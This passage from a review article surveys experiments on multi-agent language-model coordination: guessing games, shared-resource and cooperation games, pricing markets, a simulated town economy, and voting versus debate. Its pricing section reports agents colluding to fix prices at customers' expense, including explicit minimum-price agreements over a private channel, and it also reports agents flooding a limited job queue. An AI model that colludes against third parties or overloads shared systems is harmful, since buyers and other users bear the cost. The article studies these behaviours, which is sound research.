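All four did better with personas than without, but three of the four did worse when the prompt also told them to think about others. In the GPT-4.1 groups, it did not matter which characters the agents had or how diverse they were. Personas may help simply because they distinguish otherwise identical agents.

Thinking about other agents can go wrong, as it did with Qwen3. Its agents reasoned at length before answering, and when the feedback implied that 8 was too low and 9 too high, they often repeated the same reasoning without settling on a guess. Some recognised that the other agents might have changed their guesses but could not decide how to respond. Riedl reduced the problem by adding an instruction for agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it.

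### How people and models play

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with the people in Roberts and Goldstone's original experiment, in which 106 students formed 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. Players learned the direction of the error in every game, and in half the games they also learned its size (for example, "too high by 17"). The models played with the same group sizes and targets. The table shows the share of games solved when players learned the size of the error and the models reasoned step by step.

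| Players | Groups of 2–3 | Groups of 4–7 | Groups of 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 72% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 12% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 48% | 4% | 5% |

The two DeepSeek models did at least as well as people in small and medium groups. When players learned only the direction, the comparison depends on which human figures are used. Maini and colleagues (2026) report that small human groups took an average of 9.29 rounds, slower than every model they tested, but Roberts and Goldstone (2011) had reported 6.78 for the same sessions. Across group sizes, models beat people in 12 of 21 comparisons using the 2026 averages, but in only 3 using the 2011 averages.

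Agents and people differed more clearly in behaviour than in success. Agents changed their numbers in almost every round, even near the target, whereas people increasingly kept theirs. In games that gave the size of the error, 19% of people in large groups kept the same number for an entire game, but no agent did so in any condition.

The models also overcorrected. If the total was 40 too high, human groups on average lowered it by about 31, leaving it 9 too high. Groups of agents lowered it by about 55, leaving it 15 too low. Medium-sized groups of Llama agents that answered without step-by-step reasoning corrected by 1.88 times the error. At that rate, an error of 40 is still about 7 after fourteen corrections, and these groups solved none of their 25 games. But overcorrection doesn't explain every failure. Large groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents without step-by-step reasoning corrected only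 about half the error, less than people did, yet they solved 1 game in 20 while people solved 10.

People also learned from one game to the next. With each further game of the same type, they needed 0.57 fewer rounds if they knew the size of the error and 0.91 fewer if they knew only its direction. The trends for models were mostly indistinguishable from zero, and Gemini with step-by-step reasoning got slower. The agents could see all their earlier numbers and the feedback, but Maini and colleagues deleted the step-by-step reasoning after each round. Agents therefore could not look up a role they had chosen earlier, which may partly explain why they did not keep one.

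### Do stable roles cause success?

In large groups of people, stable roles are correlated with success. Roberts and Goldstone found that large groups solved the game faster when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted. The correlation comes from only four groups of ten or more people, and it did not appear in groups of two or three.

Differences between agents are not enough on their own for a group to succeed. With the plain prompt, 86% of Riedl's Llama 3.1 8B groups had agents that differed significantly from one another, but only 11% of the groups succeeded. Maini and colleagues tested groups that mixed different models, and these solved none of the medium or large games where agents were told the size of the error. Telling agents to develop a consistent and unique role made them slower in five of six comparisons, but that test used only groups of two and three, and roles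 did not help people in groups of those sizes either.

Riedl tested whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success. Neither did on its own, but the combination did, with each increasing the benefit of the other by 27%. This fits Riedl's conclusion that a group needs both, but it does not establish cause, because failing groups play for longer and have more time to develop structure. Using only the first ten rounds reduces this problem but leaves out the 23% of groups that had already finished. Riedl also estimated that the instruction to think about others raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, though the margin of error just includes zero.

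Maini and colleagues provided more direct evidence by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-14B to switch less. They rewarded an answer only if it kept the previous number and another model judged its reasons coherent, and they gave no reward for winning the game. During training, the probability that the model kept its number rose from near 0 to near 100%. Groups of models from the middle of training often solved the most games and needed the fewest rounds.

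A middle value works best, possibly because it limits overcorrection while still letting the total change. If all the agents' changes together would be 1.9 times the correction needed, having half of them stay reduces this to 0.95 times. If everyone stays, the total never changes. This experiment makes it likely that constant switching causes some of the failures, although the training also changed how the model reasoned. It does not show that lasting roles are necessary, because agents that stay half the time can take turns at random.

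A simulation by Roberts and Goldstone also suggests that players need little sophistication to coordinate. Each simulated player picked a random step size and tended to reduce it whenever the feedback changed between "too high" and "too low". When players knew only the direction of the error, simulated groups needed 10.3 rounds on average, compared with 10.5 for groups of people.

### Does thinking about others cause success?

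People who try to anticipate the group can slow it down. In each of Roberts and Goldstone's large groups, at least one person moved the wrong way near the target to offset an overreaction they expected from the others, and the groups would have been faster without this.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same habit in a task where its effect is easier to isolate. Two copies of one model had ten steps to collect eight objects without exchanging messages. In one version, an object counted only if exactly one agent picked it. In the other, both agents had to pick it at the same time.

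There is a limit to what identical agents can do in the first version. If both choose independently with the same probabilities, they pick the same one of eight objects at least an eighth of the time, whatever the probabilities are. The fastest possible run takes four steps, with 8, 6, 4 and then 2 objects left, so its probability is at most

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 27\%$$

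Yuan and colleagues called one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" and compared several ways of reasoning. These are the shares of runs in which the agents collected everything in time:

| How the agents reasoned | Must pick different objects | Must pick the same object |
|---|---|---|
| About the scene and their own best action | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| By predicting the other agent and responding | 72.7% | 86.7% |
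| By working out a division for the whole team and taking their own part | 99.3% | 100% |

Predicting the other agent helped when the two had to divide the objects and hurt when they had to meet. The predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents had to divide the objects, compared with more than 90% when they had to meet, which they already did well without predicting.

The most successful method also needs a way to tell the agents apart. When Yuan and colleagues removed the labels and set the model to give its most likely answer every time, success at picking different objects fell to 0.7%. Labels without a shared way of dividing the work did just as badly at that setting. However, the prompt helps the agents considerably by telling them to decide whether each object needs one agent or both.

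### How far the guessing game generalises

The guessing game leaves out much of what dividing up work usually involves. In the game, any agent can fill any role, and no subtask requires special knowledge. Agents doing real work can also exchange messages, and developers of teams of agents that write software often assign roles such as programmer and tester in advance.

Small changes to the game can alter the result. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let ten agents built on a small Qwen model see some of the others' past choices. Seeing more choices brought the total closer to the target in the guessing game, but worsened the results in a crowding game, where agents decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too full. They also scored the guessing game by closeness to the target, so a group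 could do well without the small differences between agents that an exact hit often requires.

Identical agents seem to have a general tendency to act alike. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues using a game that rewarded players for choosing differently. Copies of the same model made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

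All the models in Riedl's and Maini's experiments date from 2024 or 2025, but a newer model also had this problem. Chong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a game in which 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and the smaller side wins. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a slight and uncertain advantage over ten agents running the weaker Flash-Lite. When six of the 11 ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, they did worse than the weaker agents because they tended to choose the same side. Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number that it could have used to break the pattern, but few of the agents' choices followed the number, so the advantage did not return. This was a pilot with one pair of models, so it is unknown how common the reversal is.

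## Experiments on shared resources, prices and cooperation

Every player in the guessing game gains when the group hits its target. Agents that serve different users often face a harder choice. One shop's agent can protect its shop against a late order by booking a van for the whole day. But if every agent does this whenever it can, the vans stand idle for hours, and all four shops deliver fewer parcels over a month. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains from a choice that leaves them all worse off if they all make it.

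The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If both start with 1 point, they end up with these totals:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 3 |
| A defects | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating.

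### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

Suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, and that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who defects now gains 1 point, because it gets 3 instead of 2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 2. The next round takes place with a probability of 0.8, the one after that with 0.8², and so on, so the expected loss is

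$$0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots = \frac{0.8}{1-0.8} = 4$$

Defecting gains 1 point but loses 4. If the game continues with probability δ, the loss is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating earns at least as many points as defecting when δ is at least one half.

Cooperation in a repeated game can be sustained only if the players do not know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in that round because defecting cannot affect later cooperation. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even when the end is unknown, two players who always defect have no reason to change, since neither can gain by cooperating alone. In theory, then, repeated play makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee that language models will reach it.

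### GovSim and the shared lake

Many later experiments build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. If it takes 60 a month instead, the second month starts with 80 tons and the third with 40, so the lake is empty by the end of the third month. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river, use the same arithmetic.

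A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o, the best model, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most of the weaker models used up the resource in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues found that overuse rose by 22% when agents running on the four best models could not talk to each other. They also added a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months. In some runs the others persuaded it to catch less, but the overall success rate fell from 53% to 33% and the average catch per agent fell by almost half.

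Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Runs lasted four months longer on average, but the sentence also told the agents the most each could take without shrinking the resource, so they no longer had to calculate it. When tested alone, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, so some of the collapses were probably errors of arithmetic and foresight that had little to do with greed.

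Yuan and colleagues also used GovSim, without messages between the agents. With their method, which works out a division for the whole team, the agents harvested 400 units in total, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict one another. This too suggests that a group can fail to manage a shared resource because its members cannot work out who should take what.

### Four mechanisms for cooperation

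Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used games small enough that arithmetic should matter less. They told each agent to maximise its own points and matched six models in every combination. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played these games:

- In the public goods game, three players can each pay 1 point into a pot. The pot grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only half a point of its own contribution.
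- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each gain by pricing just below the other.

In one-off games, all the recent models defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and less in the public goods game. Earlier studies had linked such selfishness to reasoning training, but here models without step-by-step reasoning were just as selfish. This is weak evidence about the models' character, because defecting maximises a player's own points in a single round.

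Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that keep the original choices available but change their consequences. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the players obtained, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Average of all four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 59% |
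| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 80% |

In the repetition condition, the same players played another round with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Repetition worked well with two players but poorly with three, although the incentives are equally strong. A free-rider in the public goods game gains half a point now and loses half a point in each later round. A likely reason is that a player can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the other player who contributed.

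In the reputation setting, agents met a new partner each round and saw that partner's past behaviour. A longer record, which also covered the partner's earlier partners, reduced cooperation. In theory it should help, because it can distinguish an agent that cheated from one that defected to punish a cheat. Agents punished defectors by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time, but they did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Cooperation also rose when further rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts.

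Mediation lets an agent hand its decision to a mediator, a program whose plan everyone can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, because the two agents cooperate and get 2 points each if both delegate, and otherwise the mediator defects for the agent that delegated.

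A contract moves points between players. Suppose a player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one cooperates, the defector ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 point and the cooperator with 0 + 2 = 2. Each player now earns one point more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and chose one by vote, so the group needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding in every case. The experiment's software carried out the winning proposal exactly, but outside an experiment, someone has to collect the payments and make sure the mediator follows its plan.

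Each model's own earnings, on the same scale, show who benefited:

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 9% | 63% | 28% | 87% | 106% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 13% | 65% | 20% | 85% | 114% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 38% | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 33% | 76% | 83% |
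| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 54% | 40% | 58% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 34% | 24% | 45% |

A model can earn more than 100% because contracts transfer points from other players. Claude often lost points in these transfers. In the public goods game with contracts, it earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. GPT-4o gained little from mediation because it often failed to delegate. In some cases it correctly identified the best action in its reasoning but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

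Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn more. Without a mechanism, the cooperative models lost their users and the share of the possible gain fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the share rose to at least 99%, because users left the models that handled the mechanism badly. They could not run this simulation for reputation. The simulation included only the six original models, so it does not show whether these mechanisms would withstand an agent built to exploit them.

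### Hundreds of agents

Asking a language model for every decision becomes expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. Their prompts used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" to request "collective" strategies, and words such as "opportunistic" to request "selfish" ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini wrote 9,216 programs in total.

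The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. In a public goods game, the pot doubled before the players shared it. In a collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the players contributed. In a common pool game, players harvested a resource that regrew. Each program was told how many players had cooperated but not which ones, so players could not develop reputations.

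Willis and colleagues first mixed collective and selfish programs from the same model in groups of 4 to 256. No model was the most reliable in every game. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs still cooperated enough for a good result, while GPT's came close to the worst possible result. In the common pool game, Gemini did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 even its collective programs achieved only half of the highest possible total payoff.

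They then added selection pressure. Each of 512 simulated users had an assistant with a particular model and attitude. After four games, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random and copied that user's model and attitude with the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}}$$

where π is a user's earnings on a scale from 0 to 1. Users who earned the same copied each other half the time, and the largest possible gap raised the probability to 73%. This is a mild preference for success, but it acted over 2,000 rounds of copying. The table shows the results at the end, with welfare as a percentage of the range from the worst to the best possible total.

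| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to the greater chance that all members are collective users. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will contain only collective users. Such groups earn a lot, and others copy them. A group of 64 will almost never contain only collective users, so selfish users nearly always share in what the collective ones contribute.

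The rules of the public goods game also make it more tempting not to contribute in larger groups. A contribution of 1 point becomes 2 points for the group, but the contributor gets back only 2/*n* of a point in a group of *n*. The contributor therefore loses half a point in a group of four and 0.97 points in a group of 64. The results in the table combine this stronger temptation with the effect of group size itself. Welfare might fall less in larger groups if the personal return did not shrink.

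Being too cooperative can also make a group vulnerable. In the collective risk game, only half the players need to contribute, but groups of collective programs contributed more than that. A user could then earn more by switching to a selfish program without harming anyone, until so many users had switched that contributions fell below the threshold.

The programs could not talk or rewrite their strategies, and all three models are small and inexpensive. The strength of selection also affected the figures, but the risk was greater in larger groups throughout. Willis and colleagues present the results as a warning of where imitation may lead, not a prediction of what will happen to real assistants.

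### When agents share a model

Similarity between agents may have undermined cooperation in an experiment by Anthropic. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, and all of them adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. If their strategies had differed, some pairs would probably have continued to cooperate. But agents that know which round is the last have a reason to defect together even if they run on different models, and Anthropic does not say whether these agents knew. Similarity could also help agents cooperate, because two players who are certain to act alike can only both cooperate, for 2 points each, or both defect, for 1 point each.

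Copies can also behave very similarly when nothing in the task requires it. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". Agents in another group were free to choose any impressive project and could consult one another, but over half built one of the same two kinds of program.

The consequences were worse when agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, the programs sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

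This is a social dilemma as well as a result of the agents being similar. An agent that asks more often gets ahead only while the others hold back, so agents running on different models could also flood the queue. Willis and colleagues mention a real example in which programs competing to collect AI training data overloaded small code-hosting websites. Similarity makes such floods more likely because, if one agent discovers that asking more often helps, the others are likely to discover it too.

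Anthropic describes individual cases but does not report how often they occur. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different instructions and histories and will not all run on Claude.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

When sellers in a market cooperate to keep prices high, the buyers pay for it, but they are not players in the game. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulated market with four sellers, each with costs of 1 per item. If all four compete, the price settles at 1.33 and each earns a profit of 0.08 per round. If all charge 2.05, each earns 0.20. If one seller then cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

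The sellers face a social dilemma in which undercutting counts as defection, but undercutting also keeps prices low for customers. At the higher price, 24% of customers buy nothing, compared with 2% under competition. Anything that helps agents sustain cooperation may therefore help sellers fix prices, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents bought the same goods at the same wholesale price and sold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Even without a direct channel, the agents matched prices by reading the public listings.

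Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, since competition between sellers with equal costs can also produce them. The test is whether prices are above the competitive level. Lee measured this for four models, each the cheapest its developer offered, in markets where the sellers could not communicate. Sellers that all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 obtained 79% of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. With GPT-5 nano, prices drifted above even the most profitable level for a cartel, which harmed customers and earned the sellers no extra profit.

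Collusion also depends on the number of sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told agents built on DeepSeek-R1 to maximise long-term profit. Prices rose above the competitive level by 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Anthropic reports collusion in groups of up to eight, but its agents ran on Claude models and some had a private channel, so the results do not contradict each other.

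Lee found that mixing models made no significant difference to collusion across all markets, so the results do not show that a market is safe just because its sellers use different models. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, tended to be more collusive than same-model markets, and those that included Claude tended to be less collusive. Only the market with one seller from each of the four developers was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market.

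Keppo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired a larger model with a smaller one, with prices still 21% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one of two sellers cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one seller had less information about its rival's prices. Both differences make high prices harder to sustain over repeated rounds, because a seller that ignores future profit isn't deterred by the threat of retaliation, and a seller can't retaliate against a price cut it doesn't see.

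High prices do not always depend on reliable punishment, however. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts once prices had settled. Gemini did the most to raise prices, but the other sellers charged slightly less and took more of the profit, so it earned the least of the three models that colluded successfully. A regulator who looks for the seller with the largest profit may miss the one that led prices up. Lee also cites a market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which external enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt alone did not, so such a ban may not help much.

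### A town where prices hardly moved

In each of these pricing experiments, every seller has to set a price in every round. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun gave agents many other things to do. They placed 100 agents in a simulated town based on a lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 items on sale. The software tracked all the money in the town. Agents could work shifts, buy food, talk and move around, and those that owned businesses could set prices and pay wages.

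Regmi and colleagues compared towns that received one tourist every two hours with towns that received six an hour. Over two simulated weeks, business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busier towns, which had twelve times as many arrivals. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about 3.07 times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so they made up 20% of revenue in the busier towns, compared with 90% in the quieter ones. Owners changed the price of only about 0.3% of items, regardless of how many tourists came.

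Money given directly to agents also went mostly unspent. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each and still held almost 97% of it 13 days later. Estimates of the share they spent range from 3% to 4%, compared with 20% to 50% for human households that receive a windfall.

These agents neither competed for customers nor formed a cartel, and they rarely used the tools for doing either. In a typical run, only about 18 of 28,000 actions set a price. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the town's design partly explains why prices stayed fixed, because every item started with a price and nothing prompted the owners to review it. They did not test whether a reminder would change this. The town is therefore weak evidence about how agents set prices, but it shows that agents able to respond to a market change may not do so.

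When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23% and agents moved between wealth groups much more often. Removing the agents' long-term memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but that comparison used only six pairs of runs. The ranking of agents by wealth hardly changed over two weeks but changed considerably over 26 weeks, though only one run lasted that long.

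### What points leave out about users

An agent in CoopEval knows exactly what each outcome is worth, and Tewolde and colleagues assume that points capture everything it cares about. A user's instructions are rarely so complete. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which leaves out the size, the budget and when the user needs them. An agent that takes this literally may pursue the stated goal at the expense of things the user would have thought too obvious to mention.

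Concern for other people is one of these things, and it can change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. A user who values someone else's point at more than half of their own would want the agent to cooperate, even in a single round with a stranger. A shopkeeper may feel this way about the neighbouring shops without telling the agent. If the agent counts only its own shop's parcels, it will defect because it sees a dilemma that its user doesn't face.

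Payments between users are also more complicated than transfers of points. In CoopEval, a contract can compensate a player exactly because a point is worth the same to everyone. Tewolde and colleagues note that exact compensation can fail if, for example, someone is attached to the item they would have to give up. A shop that promised flowers for a funeral at noon may not accept any payment for losing its van that morning.

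Real users also choose assistants differently from the simulated users in Willis's model, who copy whoever earns more. People may stay with a familiar brand or avoid the trouble of switching. This could slow the spread of selfish assistants, but it would equally slow the switch to better assistants that CoopEval's most encouraging results depend on.

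## Experiments on group discussion

Agents that share a goal can still give poor answers as a group. Many developers have agents discuss a question before the group decides, hoping the agents will correct one another's mistakes. Discussion is worth the extra computation only if it produces better answers than a majority vote among agents that answer alone.

### Voting and shared errors

Suppose five agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one agent's mistake says nothing about the others. The majority is right if at least three agents are right, which has a probability of

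$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 \approx 84\%$$

Nine such agents would be right 90% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. But when each agent is wrong more often than right, voting makes the group less accurate than its members. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 32% of the time.

Shared errors remove much of the gain. Suppose each agent is still right 70% of the time, but all five make the same mistake on a fifth of the questions, perhaps because they learned the same false fact. Each agent is then right 87.5% of the time on the remaining questions. The majority is almost always right on those, but its overall accuracy is only 79%, and adding more agents cannot raise it above 80%. If the agents share all their mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single agent.

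A formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the models always err together. The nine models therefore amounted to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the "right" label was the one that most of 100 people chose.

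The best single model in Kohli's test scored 71.8%, almost the same as the vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model scored 90.5% and a vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. However, identifying the best model requires an answer key. Kohli's nine models averaged about 67.5%, so voting still helps a user who would otherwise pick one at random.

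Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

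How much a group can gain also depends on the share of questions that every model gets wrong, which the overlap between pairs of models does not determine. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls this share β. A vote, or any other method that selects one of the models' answers, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. Among 67 models, β was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems, although this figure rests on just 17 problems.

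Correlations between pairs of agents do not determine how often the whole group is wrong. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half the questions and no two agents' errors are correlated. If all three agents' errors are independent, they are all wrong on an eighth of the questions. But if the number of wrong agents is always odd, they are all wrong on a quarter, and if it is always even, they are never all wrong. A developer therefore has to count the questions that all the agents miss.

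### What debate adds to a vote

Discussion could in principle do better than any vote, because an agent may reach an answer that nobody started with. In a typical debate experiment, each agent answers alone, reads other agents' answers and then answers again. After one or more such rounds, the group votes.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this procedure with a vote on the agents' first answers. It used groups of five agents and seven sets of questions on arithmetic, medicine, logic, common sense and other subjects. The table shows average accuracy.

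| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Each agent reads only some others, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| A central agent merges the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
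| A central agent merges the answers, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Voting without debate had the best average for both models and used the fewest tokens of the group methods. Its lead was largest in arithmetic. With Qwen, the majority answer was correct 99% of the time before debate, but only 67% after five rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses. Debate did slightly better on some other subjects, such as medicine with Qwen. With a larger Qwen model, voting and the best debates were about equal on the two sets of questions tested.

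Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a mathematical model in which each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses answers in proportion to their weights. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight. Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If five answers arrive, an average of 3 are right and 2 are wrong, which changes the weights to 9 and 6. The agent is still right 60% of the time. In a particular debate, the five answers may all be right, which raises the figure to 73%, or all be wrong, which lowers it to 40%, but the average does not change:

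$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid \text{beliefs in round } t] = p_t$$

where *pₜ* is an agent's probability of giving the right answer in round *t*. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. In this example, a vote before the debate would be right 68.3% of the time. After one round it would be right 67.5% of the time, because agents that have read the same answers now tend to make the same mistakes.

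The martingale result assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them, and that each agent's belief equals the average belief of those it listens to. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate improves the expected result if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting under other assumptions. The theories are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether real agents recognise a better argument when they read one.

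*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of debate into three parts. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and on 12 others at least one agent has the right answer but the majority does not. The paper calls these 12 questions recoverable headroom. If debate recovers 6 of them, finds 1 right answer that no agent had and changes 3 of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, the group ends with 74 right.

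To test whether agents judge reasons, they removed all mention of the answer from correct and incorrect arguments of equal length. Agents leaned more towards the right answer after reading the correct argument, with both models and both sets of questions. In another of their tests, three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. This is weaker evidence that agents judge reasons, because they might also follow three messages supporting a wrong answer.

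In the main comparison, ordinary debate between four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight subjects, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 independent answers using similar compute. Most of this difference came from 60 questions on moral scenarios, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without that subject, the gain is less than one percentage point. Debate did not improve accuracy for a smaller, older Qwen model. So debate can beat voting, but the advantage is small and depends on the model.

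### Facts that only one agent has

In these experiments every agent saw the same question, so messages could add reasoning but no new facts. Discussion can help more when each agent knows something the others do not. The standard test of this is the hidden profile, a group decision in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and facts known to only one member favour the right one.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people:

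- All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has a usable school without much privacy, and that a mudslide blocks its walking trails but not its driveway.
- One agent alone knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water.
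- A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire blocks the truck.

The private facts count against the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. Each fact is nearly useless alone, because a high river matters much more if the dam is about to open, so voting cannot solve the problem. On three such tasks, agents built on GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% afterwards, compared with 73.3% for single agents that had all the facts.

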